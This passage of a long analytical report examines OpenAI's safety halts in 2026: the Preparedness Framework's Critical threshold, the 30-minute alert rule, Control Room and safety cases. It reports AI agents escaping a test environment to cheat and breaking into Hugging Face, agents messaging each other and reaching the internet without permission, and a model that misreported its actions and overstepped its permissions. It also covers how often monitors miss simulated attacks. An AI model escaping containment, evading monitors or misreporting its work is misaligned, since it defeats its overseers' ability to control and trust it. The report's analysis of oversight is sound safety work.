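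The chief executive or a delegate then decides, with or without the group's recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. But the executives who decide whether to stop are also responsible for the product launch, and the board can intervene in time only if it learns of a problem before the release.

In 2023, OpenAI made a dedicated Preparedness team responsible for the testing and the monthly reports. Accounts differ on whether the team still existed by the time of Astra. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it in July 2026, but OpenAI insisted that the team remained.

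### From "cannot rule out" to release

In early August 2026, internal tests suggested that Astra was much better at programming and cyberattacks than earlier models. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capabilities, and announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic had used the same standard of proof for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

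OpenAI then paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. These included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and better protection of the model's weights. Work that met the requirements continued. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI reported that a significant number of workloads were still paused and that it was moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first.

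OpenAI decided about each workload separately, so researchers had a fairly clear condition for restarting their own work. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, as saying that however long it took to meet the requirements, "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads."

This probably changed the arguments inside the company, because a researcher who wanted to resume an experiment had to move it to a secure environment and would have gained little by arguing that Astra was harmless. But the evidence comes from OpenAI's own managers, who gave no figures for how many teams requested or received exceptions.

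OpenAI had held back a large reinforcement learning run for future versions of Astra, and restarted it on 28 August. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it designated Astra as Critical, its first model at that level. It began rolling out Astra on 3 September, but limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers.

OpenAI presented the slowdown as an application of its rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until the right safeguards were in place. The framework required some of the measures OpenAI took, but the company chose others itself.

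| Measure | Did the framework require it? |
| --- | --- |
| Stronger safeguards while developing Astra | Yes, for any model that has reached or is forecast to reach Critical |
| Pausing Astra work that fell short of the new security requirements | In effect, because that work lacked the required safeguards |
| Halting all further development of Astra | Yes, if Astra was Critical and OpenAI had not yet specified a Critical standard. OpenAI did not do this |
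| Announcing the finding the next day | No, the duty to publish results applies to major deployments |
| Testing by government agencies and outside safety organisations | No, OpenAI could decide whether this was warranted |
| A two-week pause in training its latest models for release, including some Astra training | Not specifically. It was largely a response to a security incident |
| Restricting the advanced cyber functions | Not specifically, but OpenAI had to reduce the risk somehow |

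OpenAI never announced the complete halt described in the framework, and it never publicly described Astra as both Critical and inadequately protected. In August it had found only that Astra might be Critical, so it could argue that the condition for halting had not been met. On 1 September it announced that Astra was Critical and, in the same post, that the model's safeguards were sufficient for release.

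This may mean the early warning worked. OpenAI imposed much of the burden 25 days before the formal designation, so the safeguards were ready when it came. But a company that controls the date of the designation could also delay it until the safeguards are ready, and so never have to halt. The date on which the Safety Advisory Group first believed Astra was Critical would help distinguish these explanations. OpenAI did not give that date or the group's recommendation in either announcement.

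The framework also allowed OpenAI to lower its safeguards if a competitor released an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, provided OpenAI publicly acknowledged doing so and remained more protective than the competitor. OpenAI did not invoke this exception in its announcements about Astra.

### The evidence behind the designation

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that some of the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. All were in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better on these than OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, while writing much less text. It also discovered and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported.

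Security experts then examined how Astra performed against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it found previously unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when somebody opened a web page. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

These results are strong evidence that Astra was dangerous in the wrong hands. They are less conclusive about whether it met the exact definition of Critical, because OpenAI's published examples cover only a browser, its JavaScript engine and an operating system, and it is debatable whether those count as "many" systems. OpenAI also explained the definition to readers in slightly weaker terms, as finding and exploiting flaws "without a person guiding each step". That wording would allow an expert to guide some of the steps, whereas "without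 human intervention" allows no guidance at all. The looser reading was still the cautious one, because OpenAI was applying the stricter level to its own product.

The evidence that the safeguards were sufficient is harder to assess. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate filters and monitoring should catch some of the requests that Astra doesn't refuse. But OpenAI gave no pass mark, so readers can't tell whether a refusal rate of 88% would have delayed the release.

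Another test gave the models very difficult hacking tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 56% of tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. Zero attempts in n independent tests is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3/n, at 95% confidence. If OpenAI had run 100 tests, for example, the true rate could still be about 3%, and agents working at OpenAI's scale would then make many such attempts.

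### Had an earlier model already crossed the threshold?

Two weeks before OpenAI's announcement in August, several experts argued that the company had already failed to identify a model that reached the Critical threshold. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan (2026) collected the experts' views for Fortune in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*.

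Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, thought the unreleased model very much appeared to meet the definition of Critical. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, agreed that it did on a plain reading of the definition, because the model had worked for a weekend without help and linked several unknown flaws. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain much better how the threshold worked.

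Johnson also saw that OpenAI could object that the flaws used in the July attack might not have covered "all severity levels", which could require, for example, taking control of an operating system's core. That is a good objection to calling the model Critical for its ability to find and exploit flaws. But a model can also qualify by carrying out a novel attack on a hardened target, and that part of the definition doesn't mention severity levels. Whether the model qualifies this way depends on whether the July attack was novel and Hugging Face was a hardened target.

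OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's questions about the level but promised a technical report. On 7 August it said that earlier models, "including GPT-5.6-Sol", had been assessed as High and that Astra was not involved in the attack. It did not name the unreleased model or explain why the attack fell short of Critical. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later acknowledged that the company had underestimated the unreleased model. This makes an unexplained rating less convincing, though it doesn't prove that the High rating was wrong.

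If the critics were right, OpenAI should have halted development in July, and the August measures came weeks late. Before those measures, immediately after the breach, it had suspended runs in its research clusters where frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. The suspension was a response to what the models had done and did not settle whether they had reached the Critical level.

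The framework's wording had already caused a dispute in February, when safety experts complained that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High in cybersecurity, without required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving during large-scale use inside the company. OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if a model could also act autonomously for long periods. The framework mentions long-range autonomy when describing the risk, but doesn't list it as a condition for requiring the safeguards. The critics' reading therefore seems better, but OpenAI was responsible for applying the framework.

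### The threshold for self-improvement

The framework has another Critical threshold, for AI that speeds up AI research, and it is even harder to apply. A company reaches it with "a superhuman research-scientist agent", or when AI causes progress to be five times as fast as in 2024 for several months. OpenAI's example of the faster pace is achieving in four weeks an improvement as large as the one from its o1 model to o3.

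Critics object that OpenAI hasn't stated how it would test for either condition. There is no benchmark for a superhuman research scientist, and no measure of whether a model improves on its predecessor as much as o3 improved on o1. A company could therefore dispute whether its improvement was large enough, just as managers in the valve case changed their minds about which results mattered.

They also think the threshold comes too late. If "several months" means six, AI progressing at five times the 2024 pace would have advanced by 30 months' worth before the condition was met. Anthropic's comparable threshold is a doubling of the pace, and METR's benchmark estimate for Anthropic, about 1.9, would be less than two-fifths of OpenAI's fivefold limit. The superhuman research scientist criterion is meant to give an earlier warning, but it can do so only if someone can recognise such a system.

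Nobody outside OpenAI was checking its models for self-improvement. When outside organisations tested GPT-5.5, they assessed its biological and cyber capabilities and whether it deliberately underperformed. Critics have proposed halting development when an independent body finds that models can complete, half the time, tasks that take a skilled person two months. This threshold would be much clearer than OpenAI's wording, but slow and expensive to set up, since it would require enough two-month tasks and reliable figures for how long people take to do them.

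In November OpenAI gave four outside organisations access to some of its internal models and systems. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research would look for models that covertly work against their developers, Goodfire would analyse models during training, METR would assess alignment and monitoring, and Transluce would review OpenAI's alignment tests. None was assigned to measure how much AI was speeding up OpenAI's research.

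OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September to give evaluators the same access as employees. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but argued that their access fell short of that pledge. Apollo's team of six had four months. OpenAI could ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but could not ask it to remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

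### Rewriting the framework

On 18 August, between the warning about Astra and its designation as Critical, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that most of the document dated from 2023 and that models were now reaching levels its authors had only imagined.

OpenAI had good reasons to revise the framework. It focused on the decision to release a model, but the Hugging Face attack happened during testing. A capability threshold also gives no protection when a developer underestimates a model's abilities, as OpenAI had done. The company wanted the new version to combine monitoring, alignment and security throughout training and deployment, and planned to involve outside organisations.

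The timing was still bad. In April 2025 OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. If it had written the Critical standard then, it could have decided what Astra's safeguards must achieve before it had Astra to sell. Instead, it worked out the requirements in the same weeks that it was preparing the release. The Next Web complained that until the new framework appeared, the only number anyone could hold OpenAI to was the roughly 20% extra computing power its new monitoring used. That figure was an estimate of overhead and did not limit what a model could do.

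So far, OpenAI has not raised the threshold to accommodate its models, though some feared it would. The known changes to its practice in August made work on dangerous models slower and more expensive, and it continued to use the old scale. On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model designed to find and exploit security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the model helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown.

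OpenAI had released two Critical models in about nine weeks. Reaching that level could once have stopped development, but in practice it had come to mean releasing the model with tighter security and restricted access. This may be reasonable for a tool that helps defenders fix software flaws before attackers find them. It is still a much weaker constraint than most people would expect from a rule containing the words "halt further development".

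OpenAI does not appear to have published a revised Preparedness Framework by 4 December 2026. In May it issued a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for Californian and European law, but OpenAI (2026) said then that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

OpenAI's practice had changed more than its published rules. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It wanted this documentation to become a full safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. It called this goal "aspirational" and was still working on a framework to codify the practice. By November, OpenAI required an approved safety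 justification for every task in which a model acted as an agent, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

OpenAI gave a fuller account in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026. A model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release to customers. The people who want to proceed therefore bear the burden of proof, even if nobody has found that the model crossed a capability threshold. But OpenAI wrote only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, whereas in 2025 the group was responsible for assessing every release covered by the framework.

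InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that on 1 December OpenAI's leaders proposed that all developers should have to prove their safeguards are adequate before a model passes a shared capability threshold. OpenAI had judged for itself whether its safeguards were adequate before it released Astra.

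## OpenAI's halts over model behaviour: the 30-minute rule, the September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

Several of OpenAI's halts in 2026 followed a model's behaviour, whereas the Critical threshold concerns a model's capabilities. In July, agents broke out of a test environment and into another company's systems. In September, an agent in training reached the internet from an environment that was meant to be offline. Later that month, OpenAI shelved a new model that had misled users and overstepped its permissions in tests. The Preparedness Framework set no threshold for any of these events, and OpenAI wrote most of its rules for them afterwards.

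### The warnings before July

In July 2026, the agents escaped their isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. An unreleased research model led the attack. Nobody had told the agents to do this, and they were mainly looking for ways to cheat on the test.

OpenAI had warnings before the break-in at Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission in late May. On 5 July, after agents had overloaded an internal service, the company opened a security incident, rebuilt the service and resumed the tests. The leaders handling that incident did not know that agents had been using the service to communicate. The break-in started on 11 July, and OpenAI began to halt the tests on 19 July.

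OpenAI concedes that it should have responded faster to some of the early signals. If a rule had required stopping any run with unauthorised internet access, the team that noticed such access in May could have halted the work without first persuading anyone that it mattered. This is easier to see in hindsight, since the agents had done no visible harm at the time. Such a strict rule might also have stopped many runs over trivial faults.

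A smaller halt went better. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how employees tried out a model trained for very long tasks and saw failures that the company's tests had not covered. OpenAI paused their access, built new tests and monitoring, and restored access for limited use. It apparently had no preset threshold here either, but stopping was easy because only some of its own staff were using the model.

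### What OpenAI stopped in July and August

OpenAI gradually lifted the suspension of research runs that could execute code or reach the internet. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then reviewed the other workloads one at a time. It also quarantined the weights of the research model that had led the attack.

OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. RL is the later stage of training that rewards a model for performing tasks well. Staff used the time to secure the training environments and extend monitoring. The largest planned RL run stayed on hold until 28 August, while researchers used smaller runs to check the safeguards and gather evidence about the models' behaviour. Some smaller experimental runs remained on hold after that.

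Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls this the first time OpenAI had paused parts of AI development over safety concerns. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the attack had made them more urgent. Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote that it had paused training after the incident to harden its infrastructure. The decision probably had several causes, including Astra's abilities. But unless the company identifies what triggered a halt, its staff cannot tell what would lead to another.

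OpenAI wrote new safety and security requirements while the large run was on hold, and restarted the run once they were in place. OpenAI was satisfied on 28 August, but it published no threshold for the evidence from the smaller runs, so outsiders don't know what result would have kept the large run on hold.

### How the 30-minute rule works

The rule that OpenAI announced in August is much more specific. It has four steps:

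1. The monitoring system flags concerning activity. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of this.
2. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it issues a highest-priority alert, which pages the safety, security and research teams.
3. The teams have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alert is false.
4. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity.

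Even without a rule, staff would presumably stop an obvious attack and ignore an obvious fault in the monitor. The rule matters when, after half an hour, they still don't know what happened. The run would probably otherwise continue while they investigated, but the rule stops it and requires anyone who wants to keep it going to prove that nothing is wrong.

The 30-minute rule also changes who makes the first decision. Under the Preparedness Framework, executives decide after an advisory group makes a recommendation. The 30-minute rule lets staff on duty pause a run simply because the half-hour has expired, without waiting for an executive to weigh the danger against a launch date.

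Some decision rights remain unclear. The phrase "expected to" is weaker than "must", and OpenAI hasn't explained whether the security team can pause a run if the research team, which may have spent months preparing it, objects. In its August account of the attack, OpenAI promised clearer rules on who could stop a run and who could approve a restart, but did not say who those people would be.

The monitoring behind the rule covers all RL training and tests that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra it also covers every other use with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used for the inference being monitored (running a model to produce output), though the figure varies a lot between workloads. OpenAI uses this extra computing power even when the monitors find nothing, so a long quiet period will make the monitoring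 look wasteful.

OpenAI claimed in August that this monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It later replayed the recorded activity through the system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in this replay the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the breach. If the teams had taken another half-hour to respond, they would still have had over 29 hours before the breach.

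That is a large margin, but OpenAI ran the replay itself, after using what it learned from the attack to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour. Their success on that attack is therefore weak evidence that they would catch the next one. The replay also can't show whether tired staff would have paused the run.

### False alarms and the temptation to clear them

How often the rule interrupts work depends on two numbers:

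pauses per week = alerts per week × share not cleared in time

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a company receives 40 highest-priority alerts a week and its staff show within 30 minutes that 90% of them are false. The other 10% will lead the company to pause something four times a week.

| Alerts per week | Share not cleared in time | Pauses per week | Pauses in 13 weeks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
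| 40 | 1% | 0.4 | about 5 |
| 40 | 10% | 4 | 52 |
| 40 | 25% | 10 | 130 |
| 10 | 10% | 1 | 13 |

In the second row, staff handle 520 alerts in 13 weeks. If only one of the 52 resulting pauses follows a real violation, the other 51 are unnecessary. Researchers who have lost work to several of them will start asking responders to be more reasonable, and the responders' own experience will give them reason to agree. Pilots similarly learn from experience that landing from an unstable approach is usually fine.

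The easiest way to reduce the number of pauses is to accept weaker evidence that an alert is false. If staff begin clearing 99% of alerts instead of 90%, pauses fall from 52 to about 5. The drop would be the same whether staff had become better at investigating alerts or had stopped taking "conclusively" seriously. Another team could find out which by re-examining a random sample of cleared alerts a week later, when nobody is waiting to resume a run.

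Making the monitor less sensitive also reduces the pauses, as in the last row, but the monitor will then miss more real violations, and the 30-minute rule has no effect on violations that trigger no alert. Monitors already miss a lot. Anthropic tested its own monitoring with 40 specially designed simulated attacks, repeating the test ten times. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that half of the attacks escaped detection every time and only eight were caught every time.

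OpenAI has not disclosed how often it stops research jobs or how many of those stops followed false alerts, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. It could reassure people by publishing how many alerts it receives, what share its staff clear and how many pauses prove unnecessary.

### The alert of 20 September

On 20 September an agent in a training run found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today.

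Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that the run nevertheless continued until someone stopped it by hand, about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. Staff had expected it to stop automatically and, when it didn't, were confused about whether it should have been stopped. If this was a highest-priority alert, as an unauthorised connection to the internet presumably should be, the pause came about two hours late.

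When the run did not stop automatically, the people on duty may have concluded that the problem was not serious enough to require it. Knight Capital's staff had no automatic stop to wait for, because the firm had never connected its limit to anything that could block trades. OpenAI had one in September, but it failed, and the human responders were waiting for it to act. A simple instruction could prevent this by requiring whoever acknowledges a highest-priority alert to confirm that the run has stopped, and to stop it by hand if it hasn't.

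The delay did little visible harm because the agent only asked a chatbot some questions. That makes the incident a useful warning, but staff could also wrongly conclude that delays are harmless, since they took five times as long as the rule allows and nothing terrible happened.

### Towards automatic shutdown

OpenAI had announced in August that it eventually wanted "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". It repeated this in a letter to two members of the US Congress but declined to give them the logs from July, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). OpenAI already used a version of these procedures with customers. When it released Astra in September, its monitors could stop a customer's task automatically, and it warned that they would sometimes stop legitimate work too.

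In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every job needs permission from Control Room to keep receiving output from a model. A person or a monitoring system can withdraw that permission, and the output stops within 35 seconds. If Control Room itself fails, every job loses its permission and halts, whereas in September the run carried on because the automatic stop had failed.

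Control Room's 35 seconds are counted from when a person or system orders the stop. The 30-minute rule allows up to half an hour before an alert and another half-hour before the teams must act, so the 35 seconds are only about 1% of the longest permitted delay. Control Room would have made almost no difference in September if the reviewers had still taken two and a half hours to decide.

Pausing automatically, before anyone reviews the alert, would save much more time, but every false alert would then cause a pause. In the invented example with 40 alerts a week, the company would have 40 pauses instead of 4. If staff clear each of the extra 36 in 20 minutes, the interruptions would add up to 12 hours a week across all the company's runs. In return, a real violation would end within 35 seconds of the alert instead of continuing for up to half an hour.

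This seems a good trade-off for severe alerts about research runs, which usually lose little by waiting 20 minutes. An automatic stop would be riskier for a deployed agent that is moving money or repairing a hospital's computer system, because stopping halfway can do damage.

### The September pause and the restart

After stopping the affected run, OpenAI paused all other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models. Its existing safety case for this work assumed that the models could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, so the company could no longer rely on that safety case for its other runs.

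OpenAI required itself to confirm that it had closed the gap and to do more red-teaming (attacking its own systems to find weaknesses) before restarting. The red-teaming condition required only that the work be done, and didn't specify which findings would keep the pause in place.

Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the incident. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Is Now Training Its Most Advanced Models Without The Internet* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its red-teaming agents had found no route to the internet that they "could easily exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". The agents did find previously unknown software flaws and ways to escape from isolated machines, and OpenAI used these findings to strengthen its defences.

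The words "easily" and "concealing" make this a much weaker result than finding no route at all. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found flaws in almost every service that still had some outside connection, and that these flaws gave them limited internet access. OpenAI patched its software and tightened the restrictions. These fixes may have been enough, but the company had not said in September what would count as enough.

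OpenAI kept one restriction after the restart: frontier models now train without live internet access. It will lift this when better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company didn't describe those improvements. The models can still practise browsing on a stored copy of the web, so the restriction seems minor enough to last.

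OpenAI also abandoned the run that had reached the internet, even though its training method had correctly penalised the behaviour. Research on escalation of commitment suggests that developers would be strongly tempted to save a run that had already used so much computing power. Abandoning it is better evidence of restraint than an 11-day pause, although OpenAI did not disclose how much the run had cost or how far it had got.

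Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing alone as a reason for common standards.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

While frontier training was paused, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. The company described this case as separate from that of the models in the paused training. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the newspaper's account at length in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

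Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the new model was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had and hadn't taken. Jain said it was also worse about pushing ahead with tasks without asking the user for permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when doing so might be unsafe. OpenAI hoped to give the same base model more RL training and use it for later models.

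OpenAI does not appear to have published a pass mark for either test before it withheld the model. Jain's explanation suggests an informal standard that a new model should be no worse than the last one. This standard is easy to understand and doesn't require the company to decide how much dishonesty is acceptable. But it would let a company release a dishonest model if its predecessor was equally dishonest.

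Applied strictly, the standard would block nearly every release. If two models are equally good and a developer compares them on ten independent tests, the new one has a 50% chance of scoring lower on each test by luck alone. Its chance of scoring lower on at least one is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%. The developer therefore has to decide how much worse is too much, preferably before seeing the results. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI had done so.

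Sam Altman told CNBC that shelving a model like this was part of the normal course of business, because it would not have been good for users. By 18 November OpenAI was citing the same decision as an example of holding back a model to meet its safety standards. Both descriptions can be true, because customers don't want an agent that misreports what it has done, so OpenAI had both safety and commercial reasons to shelve the model. The decision is therefore little evidence of whether OpenAI would withhold a dangerous model that customers loved.

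### Which halts had a rule behind them

| Work halted | Known trigger fixed beforehand | What ended the halt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs with code execution or internet tools, July | None | A separate decision on each workload |
| RL training of the latest models for release, two weeks | None specific to this pause | Stronger security and wider monitoring |
| Largest planned RL run, until 28 August | None specific to this run | New requirements, written during the halt |
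| The run that reached the internet, 20 September | An automatic stop, and probably the 30-minute rule | Nothing, because OpenAI abandoned the run |
| Other work on the most capable models, until 1 October | No stated rule, but an assumption in the safety case had failed | A repaired gap and more red-teaming |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | None published | No release, with more training planned |

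OpenAI made large, expensive halts without a preset trigger, but it was slow to carry out the one halt that a rule probably required. One late response is too little evidence to judge the 30-minute rule, especially because OpenAI has since changed how it stops jobs. Still, a precise rule doesn't guarantee a quick stop, and leaders may halt work after a serious incident even without a rule.

It is less clear who made these decisions. OpenAI's announcements said that "we" had paused training or held back a model. Researchers raised the concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra and Jain explained the outcome, but this doesn't establish who made the final decision. If the same executives ordered and ended each of the larger halts, the 30-minute rule has changed who can make the first stop but not who controls the larger halts.

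### Safety cases and staged reviews

OpenAI's newer rules require people to justify starting work as well as continuing it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the safety case to older, safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that AI developers should likewise be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

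The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* groups OpenAI's September guidelines for RL training under alignment, containment and monitoring. The guidelines recommend that a severe alert page someone and automatically pause the run.

Under the guidelines, staff should also imagine how a run could go wrong before it starts, and record their dissents. A written dissent doesn't stop a run, but it makes a warning like the one in May harder to lose, and leaders who ignore it can't later claim that nobody raised the problem. The run then needs approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Other provisions cover pausing a run, returning to an earlier version of the model, and investigating incidents afterwards.

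Mowshowitz supports letting several people each block a run. He would add the board and members of the technical staff, because the three approvers all come from senior management. He also wants blocked or abandoned attempts to count as incidents. This would warn OpenAI earlier than counting only successes, but staff on duty would get many more alerts.

The reviews that OpenAI described in November rely on different protections at each stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it cannot yet trust the model's behaviour. Before employees use the model for real work, and again before customers get it, reviewers put more weight on alignment and on controls built into the product. A model that is safe enough to train in isolation might fail the review for use with the company's code and internal messages.

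Under this arrangement, three senior people should agree before a training run starts, but duty staff or a monitor can stop it. The retailer's rule divides authority in a similar way.

### A written argument or a fixed line

A safety case can deal with a danger that nobody listed when the company wrote its thresholds. It must cover the particular model, its tools and its surroundings, and it exposes the assumptions behind a decision. In September, OpenAI had no published threshold for this kind of network fault, but it had written down that its models could not reach the internet. When a model did reach it, the company had a reason to stop runs in which nothing had yet gone wrong.

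The same case shows how an argument can seem stronger than it is. Suppose, again using invented figures, that isolation has a 5% chance of failing during a run and monitoring has a 10% chance of missing the escape. If these failures are independent, the chance of an undetected escape is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5%. But detecting an escape prevents harm only if somebody then stops the run in time. If that happens for only half of detected escapes, the chance of an escape that isn't stopped in time is 0.05 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.5) = 2.75%, more than five times as high. The two assumptions OpenAI quoted from its safety case covered isolation and detection, but the slow response came after detection had worked.

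A fixed threshold would not have revealed the missing step either, but it has other advantages. A duty engineer can apply it at night without reading a long document. Outsiders can notice when the company changes it and, if they can see the measurement, check whether the company obeyed it. With safety cases, approvers can accept a slightly weaker argument for each new run without changing a rule. The people who write the case usually want the run to go ahead, and they know the system better than the reviewers do.

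A company can combine the two by setting a measurable limit for each important assumption. If a safety case depends on isolation, one confirmed connection to the live internet should stop every run that relies on the same isolation. If it depends on a quick response, the company should suspend approval when staff take longer than 30 minutes in a drill, until they pass another one. For example, OpenAI's guidelines recommend a blocking threshold for models recognising that they are being tested.

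Outside assessors may make OpenAI's safety arguments easier to trust. ITPro reports that METR will focus on OpenAI's largest RL run, and OpenAI intends the outside assessments to complement its safety cases. The assessors may be able to report less about how OpenAI's staff argue over a halt. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo Research can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee told Apollo that a manager had pressed the duty team to clear an alert, Apollo might be unable to publish the claim, although it could disclose that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

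## A shared limit for all developers: the perplexity proposal and its critics

A company that halts alone suffers all the losses from halting, but the danger also depends on what its rivals do. Anthropic gave this as a reason for withdrawing its promise to pause, and OpenAI has given it as a reason for common standards. On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits that all developers would share, based partly on how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December that such a limit could stop a weaker model and let a stronger one through.

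### Why stopping alone may change little

Suppose three companies are training similar models, and each has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe this year. (These figures are invented.) If the chances are independent, the total risk is 1 − 0.99³, or 2.97%. If one company stops, the total falls to 1.99%. But suppose its customers and some of its staff then move to the other two companies, which hurry as a result. If that raises the risk from each to 1.5%, the total is 1 − 0.985², or 2.98%, so the first company has given up its business without reducing the total risk.

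The result depends on how strongly rivals react, which is disputed. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, arguing that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. In Washington, Qian asked how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the US would lose less by slowing down than people assume, because followers learn from the leader. It puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work so closely. This argument is less reassuring to OpenAI and Anthropic about each other, since both are already at the frontier.

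Tech Trenches' sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back a Mythos model from February to June. Outsiders can't check this, and a company has reason to present its caution as a sacrifice.

A halt by one company might still reduce the total risk if others copy it. Amodei calls this a race to the top. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in that practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz accepts that this happens but objects that Anthropic's example also encourages others to race towards more powerful AI.

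With a common limit, all three companies in the example would stop at the same point, and none would lose customers to a rival that carried on. Inside each company, a manager who wants to continue should no longer be able to argue that stopping is pointless because everybody else will go on. They would have to claim that a rival is cheating or that the measurement is wrong, and somebody could investigate either claim. A limit that also bound its competitors would remove one of the reasons Anthropic gave for dropping its promise to pause. No AI company has tried such a limit, so its effect on internal arguments is only a prediction.

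### What log-perplexity measures

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a very large body of text. Log-perplexity, also known as pretraining loss, measures how badly it predicts text that it has not seen before:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p<sub>i</sub>

N is the number of tokens in the test, and p<sub>i</sub> is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A perfect prediction has a probability of 1 and adds nothing, so a lower figure is better.

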